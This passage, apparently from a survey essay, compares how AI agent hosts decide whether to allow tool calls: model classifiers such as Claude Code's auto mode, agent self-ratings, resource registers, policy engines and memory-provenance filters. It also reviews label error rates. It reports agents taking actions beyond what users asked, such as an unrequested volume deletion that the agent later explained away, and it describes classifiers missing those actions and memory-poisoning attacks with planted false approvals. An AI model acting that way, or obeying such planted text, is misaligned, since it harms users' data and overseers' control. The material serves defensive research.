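The engine allowed none of the 95 calls. The label for the arguments alone would have blocked all of them, and the label for the tool would have blocked 94. Both labels depend on whether the call matches the user's request, and a payment to a stranger doesn't match a request to refund Bob, regardless of the surrounding text. The risk label isn't based on such a comparison, which may be why it changed more often. Even if the cases were independent, zero in 95 would be compatible with a true rate of allowed calls of up to about 3 percent.

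The labels for action and clarity moved only slightly, but even small movements matter here. Ma and colleagues say that text the agent retrieves cannot affect these two labels because they depend only on the user's request. However, a single prompt produces all five labels, and it includes the tool results. Nothing forces the model to follow its instructions about which material to trust. Some of the movement may be ordinary variation between runs, which could also account for part of the 16.8 percent. A host could settle the matter by estimating the two labels in a separate step that receives only the request. The design allows this, but the experiments didn't do it.

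*RATION* (2026) describes a related design that makes more of its estimates early. A model labels each tool "Read", "Write" or "Execute" before any task begins. After a request arrives but before the agent starts work, the model assigns it to a category and extracts any limits the user stated, for example that the agent should e-mail a report to one named address and send at most two messages. If a tool stays the same between tasks, its label can't change from one call to the next, and a person can review it. But an early label can't take account of the particular call, so "Write" covers both the payment to Bob and the payment to Eve.

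Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the engine "cannot verify that the inferred meta-attributes are correct". They present their safety claims as test results and offer no formal guarantee that the labels are right. The rules can limit the harm from a wrong risk label as long as the alignment labels are right, but if the model misjudges what the user wanted, no later rule corrects the error.

### An agent that rates its own actions

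OpenHands, a toolkit for building coding agents, gets an estimate more cheaply. It adds a "security_risk" field to the tools that can change something, and the acting model fills it in as it writes the call. The system reads the value without running a second model, so the rating adds almost no time or cost.

A separate component decides what to do with the risk rating, which can be low, medium, high or unknown. As *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) explains, this lets developers change the policy without changing the code that assesses risk. By default, the system asks a person to confirm any action rated high or unknown and runs the rest. A cautious organisation can lower the threshold to medium.

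Choosing a threshold is a problem for any rule that uses an estimate. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) discusses monitors that act on a model's probability that something is sensitive. A high threshold lets harmful actions through, and a low one stops safe actions. The choice is similar in OpenHands, which uses levels instead of probabilities. If deleting a storage volume is rated "medium", the default runs it without asking. A lower threshold would make OpenHands ask first, but it would also interrupt the user for every other medium action.

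A more basic weakness of self-rating is that it repeats the agent's mistakes. If the PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, as it later claimed, it would probably have rated the deletion on the same assumption. MetaPermit partly shares this problem because the same model served as agent and labeller in the main tests, though it did the labelling in a separate query with its own instructions.

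OpenHands' documentation is inconsistent about what produces the rating. The guide says the analyzer uses a separate model, but the architecture description says the agent rates itself. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, supports the latter. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the rating as a second opinion.

The guide warns that an attacker can manipulate the model and recommends adding analyzers that use fixed patterns. When several analyzers run together, the highest rating applies, so a model's "low" can't cancel a "high" from a pattern. The fixed patterns recognise known dangers, and the model rates actions that nobody wrote a pattern for.

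### A second model as reviewer

In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model (the classifier) reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) introduced the mode as a middle way between approving every action by hand and approving none by hand. The classifier gives the verdict itself rather than filling in attributes for a policy engine.

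Fixed rules still decide some actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the system first applies the user's or organisation's own rules, with some exceptions, then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands that no rule covers. An organisation can block an action completely with a deny rule, which applies before the classifier runs.

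The classifier follows more than twenty written rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and checks whether the user authorised the action. Some rules block an action whatever the user says, while others don't apply if the user has specifically described the action. But the rules are ordinary sentences, and the model interprets them and applies their order of priority. An auditor can read the rules but can't list every decision they will produce.

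Anthropic chose different inputs for the estimating model than Ma and colleagues did. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. Claude Code's own classifier requests also omit tool results, which can contain hostile text from files and web pages. In Anthropic's tests, adding both the explanations and the tool results back made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

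The drawback is that the classifier has no information about where a value came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish an identifier the agent found through a query from one it made up. MetaPermit can distinguish the two because its model reads the results, but this also allows hostile text in those results to influence its labels.

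Auto mode also uses facts that the organisation supplies. Administrators can list trusted repositories, storage buckets and internal domains, and Anthropic tells them in its configuration guide to describe these as they would to a new engineer. They can also name the systems that count as production. Until they do, the classifier relies on broad guesses, such as treating any host with "prod" in its name as sensitive. Naming the systems replaces the guess with something closer to a record, although the classifier still has to interpret the description and match the action to it.

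The deletion of "checkout-tmp-2" should fail under the default rules even if nobody has listed the volume, because they block the deletion of any data-holding resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. The classifier would need to detect only that the engineer had said "leftover storage" and the agent had chosen the volume itself, not that the volume was in production. If the volume was left over, the engineer would just have to confirm the deletion once.

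### Auto mode's error rates and the human alternative

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default has since changed to Claude Sonnet 5. The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
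|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number" because those actions came from real sessions. It represents about nine of 52 actions, and a sample that small is consistent with a true rate from roughly 9 to 30 percent.

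In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. This matters to the case for estimates because whether a user agreed to a particular action is the kind of fact that no register holds and that a model is supposed to supply. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

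How bad 17 percent is depends on the alternative to the classifier, which in practice is often a person clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They caught the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers caught 6 that auto mode allowed.

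This is strong evidence that routine approval protects people poorly, but weaker evidence about careful review. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and an engineer asked to approve deleting her own company's database might pay more attention. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the substituted commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch than the overeager but plausible actions in the March sample.

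Its data from real use agree, but they are weak evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, so these figures are estimates. Anthropic also didn't assign people to the two modes at random, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

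After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic improved it mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. The share of all Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Claude Code now also checks for unsaved work itself before a command that might discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The model still makes the decision, but it no longer has to guess whether there is unsaved work to lose.

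For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions. Its own figures suggest that this works only if approval requests are rare. The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 3 percent of requests to approve a single action and 39 percent of requests to approve a whole plan.

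## The case for using the record where one exists and a model where none does

Claude Code's classifier may have to judge both whether a system is in production and whether the user agreed to the action. The third position separates these questions, so the host looks up the first in a register and uses a model only for the second.

*One requirement, many failure paths*, an August 2026 post by Microsoft's Responsible AI team, gives developers a test for choosing between a rule and a classifier. If a typed field determines the answer, they should write a rule and check that it runs everywhere it should. A typed field holds a defined kind of value, such as a stage that is either "test" or "production". If no field separates a good request from a bad one, they should use a classifier.

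This arrangement limits the damage from a bad estimate. If the model is wrong about which leftovers the engineer wants removed, it can delete the wrong test volume, but it can't delete a volume that the register lists as production. If a classifier also decided which volumes were production, it could get both questions wrong for the same reason, such as a misleading name.

### How the specification keeps the sources apart

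Developers can build this with Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), which has separate fields for the host's facts, classifiers' evidence and tool descriptions. The host can stop the agent at eight points, including just before and just after a tool call, and pass a snapshot of the situation to the policy engine. The engine stores nothing between checks, so Microsoft explains that the snapshot must include any session information a rule needs. The host must therefore look up the volume's stage and add it to the snapshot.

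If a rule also needs a model's estimate, the developer declares an "annotator", which can be a classifier, a language model or an outside service, and chooses its input. According to *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the Agent Governance Toolkit's overview of Microsoft's implementation, the engine writes each annotator's answer only under that annotator's name. A classifier therefore can't overwrite the register's entry, even if hostile text has caused it to give a wrong answer.

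For the deletion of "checkout-tmp-2", a simplified input might look like this, with invented names for the stage, the model's answer and the supplier's claim:

```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": { "value": { "volume": "checkout-tmp-2" } },
  "snapshot": { "volume_stage": "production" },
  "annotations": { "user_asked_for_this_volume": "unclear" },
  "tool": { "name": "delete_volume", "reversible": "yes" }
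}
```

A developer who accepts the third position could write rules that give these verdicts:

| Stage in the register | Model's answer: did the engineer ask for this volume? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| production | any | Deny |
| test | yes | Allow |
| test | no or unclear | Escalate to the engineer |
| no entry | any | Escalate to the engineer |

The engine denies this deletion regardless of the model's answer. If the register listed the volume as test storage, the model's answer would determine whether the host asks the engineer first. No rule uses "reversible = yes", because that is the supplier's unchecked claim. If the host restored a deleted volume, it could add its own finding to the snapshot and write a rule that uses it.

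The format permits these rules but doesn't require them. A developer could also write a rule that allows the deletion because a classifier guessed "test". The rule's author also has to know where each value came from, because the field names don't always show this. The snapshot includes the arguments of the tool call, which the agent's model wrote, so a tool with a "stage" argument would put the model's guess in the snapshot. Conversely, if a developer sets up the resource register as an annotator, its entry will appear among the annotations, next to the classifiers' guesses.

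The author also chooses what happens when no rule applies. According to its error message, the e-mail check in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* blocks external recipients. Its rule blocks only addresses ending in "@example.net", and the default verdict is "allow", so a message to any other outside domain would go through. That is acceptable in a 20-minute exercise, but a developer who copied the pattern for deletions would allow every deletion they had forgotten to write a rule for.

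ACS denies the action when something breaks, for example when the manifest (the developer's configuration file) is malformed or refers to a missing path. But a blank value inside a rule may not count as an error. In Rego, the language of the tutorial's rules, a condition that depends on a missing value doesn't hold. A rule that denies deletion when the stage is "production" would therefore not apply to a volume with no stage, and a default of "allow" would let the deletion through. To prevent this, whoever writes the rules has to include the last row of the table explicitly. Escalation also requires an approval system, since Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* requires the host to send the action to one or block the action if there is none.

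The engine gives consistent verdicts only if the annotators' answers stay the same. If a classifier returns "yes" today and "unclear" tomorrow, the verdict can change too, as it did in MetaPermit. Under the rules above, though, this can happen only to volumes that the register lists as test storage.

### Labels worked out from recorded facts

A host can sometimes use records to label material that nobody has classified. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that attaches labels to data as an agent reads it, then works out labels for whatever the agent produces.

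Suppose Alex asks an agent to answer his e-mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see them yet, has asked about them. The first message is readable by Alex and Priya, and the second by Alex and Marco. Once the agent has read both, only people who could read both may receive its reply:

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

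The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, it could. The list of recipients determines whether the agent has to ask, so it doesn't need a classifier to estimate whether the reply reveals sales figures.

The method is cautious, so it would also stop a reply to Marco that said nothing about sales. It doesn't solve the problem of the joined postcodes and diagnoses, because the new table gets the stricter of the two original labels, which is still low if both were low. The ACS snapshot has a place for such labels, but the host has to keep track of them.

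### A correct rule in too few places

In the August post, Microsoft tried this division of labour on a demonstration agent for bank support. Under the written requirement, the agent must have verified authorization before it reads or changes the data of anyone in a sensitive risk tier ("high net worth", "VIP" or "restricted").

The team looked for failures with ASSERT, its own open-source testing tool. According to responsibleai's *ASSERT*, the tool generates conversations from a written requirement, runs them against an agent and has a language model judge the results. It can also record the agent's tool calls, which matters here because the requirement is about the order of the agent's actions. An answer containing a VIP's balance looks the same whether or not the agent checked the authorization first.

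The tests showed that the deposit account service had a sound check. It used a fixed rule, ran on the server and would have covered a new VIP deposit account automatically. But the loan, brokerage and client record services came later, and none of them called this check. A developer who tested only the rule would have found nothing wrong.

The team then wrote a rule in ACS that applied the same risk-tier test across the services, and compared the rule with a defensive prompt, which tells the agent to follow the requirement but doesn't enforce it. On the same 72 test prompts, the original agent violated the requirement 8 percent of the time, the agent with the defensive prompt 6 percent, and the agent with the ACS rule never. All three versions handled the legitimate requests correctly.

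If the percentages refer to all 72 prompts, the original agent had six violations and the agent with the defensive prompt had four, so the defensive prompt appears to have prevented only two. The absence of violations under the rule is more convincing than the sample size suggests, because the rule withholds any result marked with a sensitive tier, however the customer words the request.

But the new rule could develop the same fault as the old one. The version Microsoft printed applies only to tools in a set called "read_tools", so somebody presumably has to add the tools of any fifth service. It also relies on every service to report a tier, and it treats a customer with no tier as "standard". The fix therefore extends to new services without new code, as claimed, only if their tools are in the set and they report a tier.

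The printed rule checks a tool's result before the agent receives it, which is early enough to withhold a customer's file. A deletion would already have happened by then, so the host needs the volume's stage before it calls the tool.

### Claims of authority that no field could settle

The bank agent's second problem was people who claimed authority that nobody had verified. For instance, someone might insist that a manager had already approved access to an account. These requests were otherwise well formed, and no field in the bank's data distinguished them from legitimate ones.

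The original agent already checked for suspicious keywords, and its instructions distinguished authentication (proving who you are) from authorization (what you are allowed to do). The team compared it with a hardened prompt and an ACS classifier on 120 new cases. Both reduced violations to zero, but the agent wrongly handled 47 percent of legitimate requests with the hardened prompt and 27 percent with the classifier.

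The original agent's rate was also 27 percent, so the classifier seems to have stopped the violations without making the service worse for honest customers. Microsoft's claimed improvement on this measure is therefore over the hardened prompt, not the original agent. An agent that mishandles more than a quarter of legitimate requests is still far from ready for a real bank, even if the classifier didn't cause the errors.

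These results are weak evidence about real use. ASSERT generated synthetic cases, and a language model judged the outcomes. Microsoft built both the testing tool and the controls, and its *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) promotes the two as parts of one workflow. According to the bank-support post, the figures illustrate the method and don't show how common such failures are in production. Even if all 120 cases had been illegitimate requests, zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 2.5 percent. Some of the cases were legitimate, so the uncertainty is larger.

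The coverage fault doesn't depend on these percentages. A developer can confirm it by checking which services call the rule.

### Splitting one decision between a model and a record

Microsoft gives each question to either a rule or a classifier. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more finely for an agent's long-term memory. A model judges what kind of claim a text makes, while a record of how the text arrived limits what the agent may use it for.

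In one example, a user asks her assistant to summarize a review of password managers. The page contains a hidden line with a claim that her team has approved a product called LockNest and an instruction to remember this. Three weeks later she asks which password manager the team should roll out, and the assistant recommends LockNest because of an approval she never gave. The page was a valid source for the content of the review but not for her team's decisions.

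SAFE-Mem prevents this by ranking claims by how much they bind the agent:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description only reports what a source said, while an attribute is a fact about someone or something. A preference guides choices made for a person, and a rule applies whenever its conditions are met. A permission changes what the agent may do or whom it may trust.

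The model assigns each claim $c$ a kind, $\kappa(c)$, from this list when it extracts the claim from a text. The claim's authority, $\alpha(c)$, is the highest kind that its source is entitled to establish, and it comes from the host's record of the channel. The user's own messages can establish anything up to a permission. Another person in a conversation can establish attributes, and web pages, e-mails and documents can establish only descriptions. The agent may use the claim up to the lower of the two levels:

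$$\lambda(c) = \min(\kappa(c), \alpha(c))$$

When a request arrives, a model estimates what kind of claim an answer needs, and the system withholds every claim below that level. Suppose that the user had pasted the review into a message that also said, "Remember that we only buy EU-hosted services." The two stored claims would work as follows:

| Stored claim | Kind, from the model | Source, from the channel record | Level | "What did that review say?" | "Which password manager should we roll out?" |
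|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team buys only EU-hosted services | rule | user's message | rule | Available | Available |
| The team has approved LockNest | permission | web page | description | Available | Withheld |

The model labels the false approval a permission, but this has no effect because the page can supply only descriptions. Each claim also has a scope, so one person's authority does not extend to another. The user can raise a claim's level by asking the agent to keep something from a document. A model decides from her words alone whether she asked for this and what kind of claim she meant. The document's text affects only which of its claims her request covers.

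Li and colleagues tested the system on MPBench, a benchmark in which false claims are planted in material an agent reads, and the agent is later asked a question that could lead it to use them. The table covers 2,999 of these attacks and 249 genuine requests to remember something. A-MemGuard, a rival defence, checks stored memories for consensus, and TMA-NM withholds everything derived from outside material.

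| Defence | GPT-5.6-terra: attacks succeeded | GPT-5.6-terra: requests to remember honoured | GPT-4o-mini: attacks succeeded | GPT-4o-mini: requests to remember honoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 49.8% | 79.5% |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1% | 70.3% | 41.0% | 73.5% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% | 6.2% | 85.9% |

TMA-NM resembles a rule that accepts only the user's own records. It stops about as many attacks as SAFE-Mem with one model and more with the other, but it loses most of what users asked the agent to remember. This happens because those requests usually arrive alongside outside material. SAFE-Mem avoids this loss by assigning authority to each sentence separately.

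SAFE-Mem's protection comes from its filter. The system also stores and retrieves memories differently from the other systems, but without the filter, 62.3 percent of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded. Withholding low-level claims also protects better than labelling them correctly and letting the model decide whether to respect the label. When Li and colleagues showed the model these claims marked as descriptions only, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.6 to 6.2 percent on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2 to 19.6 percent on GPT-4o-mini.

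The system applies the labels again when the agent calls a tool. In a test on patient records, one user planted false reasoning in a shared memory so that another user's questions would retrieve the wrong patient's data. The agent wrote code for the wrong patient in response to 72.4 percent of the victim's questions, but none of it ran because the patient's identifier appeared only in memories belonging to someone else. Without the scope check, 44.4 percent of the attacks succeeded.

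The estimates still matter. If the model classifies "Which password manager should we roll out?" as only a request for a report of what sources say, the false approval passes the filter. Li and colleagues compared the model's judgements with their own on 150 requests. GPT-5.6-terra correctly separated requests for a description from all others in 94.0 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 85.3 percent, which may explain part of the difference in successful attacks. They also report 84 percent agreement on whether a sentence asks the agent to keep something, but this figure is hard to interpret because they say they labelled 100 sentences and describe only four disagreements.

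SAFE-Mem also did poorly in 2,607 harmless cases where a page or e-mail only suggested something about the user. With SAFE-Mem, the agent later stated the suggestion as fact in about half of these cases, compared with about 64 percent without the defence and about 5 percent with TMA-NM.

The extra work is moderate. SAFE-Mem needs 18 to 20 percent more model calls than an undefended memory, while A-MemGuard needs 88 percent more.

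If the engineer had mistakenly told her agent last month that "checkout-tmp-2" was test storage, SAFE-Mem would give her statement full authority, so the host would still need to check the resource register.

### Hard cases and blank entries

A defender of the strict position can object that a classifier still decides the hard cases. The register stops the deletion of a production volume. But if it lists a volume as test storage while an engineer is still using it for an experiment, only the model's interpretation of her request protects her work. Anthropic's figures suggest that models are bad at this kind of interpretation, since most of the misses the company examined in its March tests were mistakes about what the user had agreed to.

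The objection is strongest where the organisation could have kept a record but chose not to. The bank's classifier had to judge claims of authority because no field recorded who had approved what. If managers had to enter their approvals in a system, the agent could look up a claimed approval and refuse the request if it found none. A rule could then handle the second problem, like the first. Before adding a classifier, a developer should ask whether somebody could record the missing fact at reasonable cost.

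This reply doesn't help with the engineer's intention, which she may never have stated precisely. Under the strict position, the system can only ask her or refuse. Under the third position, it can do the same when the model is unsure, but not when the model is confident and wrong.

Supporters of estimates object that a record is no help where it is blank. A rule about production volumes has no effect on a volume that nobody registered, just as the bank's rule had no effect on services that never called it. If the host escalates every blank, staff at an organisation with a patchy register will get constant requests, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. If the host lets a model fill the blanks, the model will make more of the decisions as the register falls further out of date.

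A blank is easy to detect if the rule's author remembers to check for it. The host can count how often the register had no entry, find out who owns the unlisted volumes and ask them to supply the stage. If a classifier filled the gap without reporting it, the host wouldn't know this work was needed.

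## How often model estimates and records are wrong

Whether a host should rely on its register or on a model depends partly on how often each is wrong. Researchers have measured errors in both, but mostly for labels other than a storage volume's stage. The best evidence covers personal data, agents' tools and the severity of software flaws.

An error rate also depends on what the researchers count as the right answer. If they score a model against an official record or people's judgements, every disagreement counts as the model's mistake, even when the record or the people are wrong.

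### Labels for personal data

In June 2026, Meta described on its engineering blog how it classifies data so that other systems can enforce privacy rules, such as limits on how long to keep it. The classifier mistook a field called "age" for personal data. The field belonged to a caching pipeline, which keeps temporary copies of data, and held the time after which a copy expires. This mistake can put needless restrictions on the whole pipeline.

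Rewriting the model's instructions didn't reliably fix the error. Meta fixed it by showing the model the code that defined the field and a trace of where the data came from. Missing information also explains the guess that "checkout-tmp-2" is test storage, since the name doesn't include the fact that would correct it.

Meta gives no error rates, but its account shows how easily a team can misjudge them. Meta normally scores its classifier against labels that people have reviewed. In one run, it used the same model's earlier labels instead, and the classifier appeared to improve. Scoring against the human-reviewed labels showed that the apparent gains were a drift away from the intent of the privacy policy. Another classifier had high overall accuracy because it labelled almost everything non-sensitive, but it missed much of a rare sensitive category. For example, if 5 percent of a company's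 data is sensitive, a program that labels everything non-sensitive is 95 percent accurate but finds none of the sensitive data.

Fixed rules settle about 85 percent of Meta's requests, and the model handles the rest using roughly 400 times as much computing power. The 85 percent figure doesn't measure how often the rules are right. In a trial run, one broad new rule raised the share of data that the system classified automatically but identified less of the data in a sensitive category, so Meta narrowed the rule before it took effect.

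Two studies from 2025 tested the accuracy of such labels on tables, using the datasets' own annotations as the truth. *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (2025) compares GPT-4o with two other detection tools, CASSED and Presidio. GPT-4o missed fewer columns of personal data than either tool on real datasets, including medical records, but did clearly worse than CASSED on a synthetic one. A company therefore can't assume a published error rate will hold for its own tables.

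Models can also err in different directions on different data. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025), most models correctly recognised columns of generic ID numbers but classed them as harmless, so they found very few of the sensitive ones. On humanitarian data, they mostly erred towards caution. Of the harmless tables that gpt-4o-mini wrongly flagged, it rated 75 percent highly sensitive. Qwen's errors were mostly on borderline tables, which it rated "medium" and the annotators had marked non-sensitive. Some of those errors may only reflect a different view of where sensitivity begins.

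### Labels for an agent's tools

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's o1 could label tools for an agent's policy engine. Their system, SEAGENT, gives each tool fixed labels before the agent starts work, then applies rules to how information flows between tools. Human annotators and o1 separately labelled 80 tools, with the human labels taken as correct.

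Ji and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels that matched and $p_e$ is the share that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Attribute | Possible values | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | local, external, physical | 1.00 |
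| Whether its output can be trusted | trusted, unfiltered | 0.92 |
| What it does | read, write, execute | 0.89 |
| Whether its output is personal | general, personal | 0.87 |
| How sensitive the operation is | low, moderate, high | 0.77 |

The overall kappa was 0.95, but only one of the five attributes reached that level, and their average was 0.89. The overall figure is probably higher because pooling the attributes lowers the estimate of chance agreement by including pairs that can never match, such as "local" and "high", which are values of different attributes. Kappa for sensitivity was 0.77. If chance alone would produce 40 percent agreement, the model and the annotators agreed on about 86 percent of the 80 tools and differed on about 11.

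One of those tools opens web pages. The annotators rated it "moderate" because it could help with phishing, but the model rated it "low". A SEAGENT rule blocks every tool rated above "low" when the call follows from unvetted text in a database. With the model's label, that rule wouldn't apply, and text planted in the database could send the browser to a phishing page.

For this reason, Ji and colleagues had people check and correct the model's labels before they tested SEAGENT's defences. No attack in the AgentDojo benchmark then succeeded, whereas 39 percent succeeded against an unprotected agent. This is good evidence that the rules work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how well SEAGENT would work with the model's uncorrected labels.

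The comparison also can't detect errors that the annotators and the model share. Both used the same functional descriptions of the tools, so if a supplier had described a tool falsely, both might have given it the same wrong label.

### Severity ratings for software flaws

Studies of software vulnerabilities use much larger samples. A public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each known flaw an entry, often with a severity score from 0 to 10. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), assessors choose a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether a victim has to click on something, and a fixed formula turns those values into a score. The scheme resembles a policy engine because people or models judge the attributes and a program computes the result.

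Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, had six models choose the eight values for more than 31,000 entries, based only on each entry's short description. The truth was the set of values already in the CVE list. GPT-5 did best and matched 79 percent of the values on average. Always choosing the most common value would have matched 57 percent. Its lead varied a lot between metrics:

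| Metric | GPT-5 correct | Most common value correct |
|---|---|---|
| Does a victim have to do something? | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| How difficult is the attack? | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| How badly does it disrupt the service? | 68.0% | 39.7% |

If GPT-5's errors on the eight metrics were independent, it would get a whole entry right about 15 percent of the time, which is the product of its accuracies on each metric. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same difficult entries.

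All six models were marked wrong on service disruption for the same 28.7 percent of entries. Jafarikhah and colleagues think the descriptions leave out information the models needed. But some of the official values might also be wrong, and nobody can tell the two explanations apart while the official list is used as the answer key.

Longer descriptions don't necessarily help. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models the full reports that outside researchers had submitted to Huntr, a platform that pays for them. These researchers usually earn more for more severe flaws, so they have a reason to describe the worst case. The study treated the values that the researcher and the software's vendor had agreed on as correct.

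The best prompts produced the correct severity level (none, low, medium, high or critical) for 49.6 percent of 240 reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2 percent. Extra training raised one small model's accuracy to 56.3 percent, but Feng and colleagues chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is optimistic.

Most errors were overestimates of severity. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45 percent of the reports too high, and one scored 91 percent too high. When the prompt included an example report, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Feng and colleagues suggest that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, whereas a low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, which reports rarely provide. This bias towards caution does harm if a model rates most flaws "high",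 because the urgent ones then have to wait behind many that aren't urgent.

Most of the models in this test are now old, and Feng and colleagues didn't run the full benchmark on the newest ones, but they did try Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports. One showed that a user could change an account's e-mail address without entering a password. The model scored the flaw 6.1 on the grounds that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. When the researchers had the report rewritten to separate what the reporter had demonstrated from what the reporter claimed, the same model scored the flaw 4.2.

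It isn't clear that the model's score of 6.1 was too high. Huntr's published score for this flaw is 8.1, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists 3.5. Feng and colleagues think Huntr's score also counts the account takeover, in which case it involves the same leap as the model's. Huntr and the NVD published different scores for three of the four reports.

### How often official scores disagree

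NIST runs the NVD, which many governments and industries rely on for severity scores. Hundreds of other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, also publish entries and may score them. They include software vendors such as Microsoft and platforms such as Huntr.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's scores with the authorities' scores for the same flaws. In one analysis, the scores conflicted for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws, or 61 percent. The study treated neither source as the truth, so this is a rate of disagreement, not error. If every flaw had one correct score, at least one source would be wrong in each conflict, and the two sources' average error rate would be at least 30.6 percent.

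But some flaws have more than one defensible score. If one version of a program comes with a security feature switched on that makes an attack harder, and the original version leaves it off, a lower score can be right for the protected version only. Zhang and colleagues discussed the conflicting scores with NIST, six numbering authorities and other experts, and concluded that some conflicts were justified while others might be human error.

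Comparing records from the same source excludes differences of opinion between organisations. Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft's flaws by identical description, type of weakness and product. Microsoft gave different values to flaws in the same group in 75 of the 159 groups, and the NVD did so in 62. Organisations often write descriptions from templates, so flaws in the same group may differ in ways the text doesn't mention. Even so, if the official values are the answer key, a model that reads only this text and always gives the same answer to it must get at least one flaw wrong in each inconsistent group. Part of the models' measured error therefore comes from the records.

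People are also inconsistent when they score the same vulnerability twice. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wunder and colleagues in which 68 percent of participants changed their ratings the second time.

Many entries have been missing altogether from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*, the NVD's backlog of unprocessed vulnerabilities grew from 13,000 in February 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. The NVD published about 40,000 entries in 2024, so the backlog equals roughly eight months of entries at that rate. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST had neither cleared the backlog nor kept pace with new submissions.

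In April 2026, NIST said it would concentrate on the riskiest flaws because vulnerability submissions had risen 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). It moved unprocessed entries from before March 1 into a category called "Not Scheduled" (The Hacker News, 2026). It also stopped routinely giving its own score where a numbering authority had already provided one.

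The new policy will make conflicts rarer but won't make any score more accurate. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that when a flaw has only one score, users may assume NIST agrees with it. In the researchers' data, 73 percent of the authorities typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric when both had scored a flaw. The share fell to 48 percent when the researchers counted every lone score as agreement.

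A company's resource register may have a much lower error rate than these figures, because recording whether a volume is in production is simpler than judging how severe a flaw is. The backlog is more relevant, since a company's staff can also fall behind in recording new resources. A register is harder to check from outside, though, because it is usually private and holds only one entry for each resource.

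### Whether confidence helps

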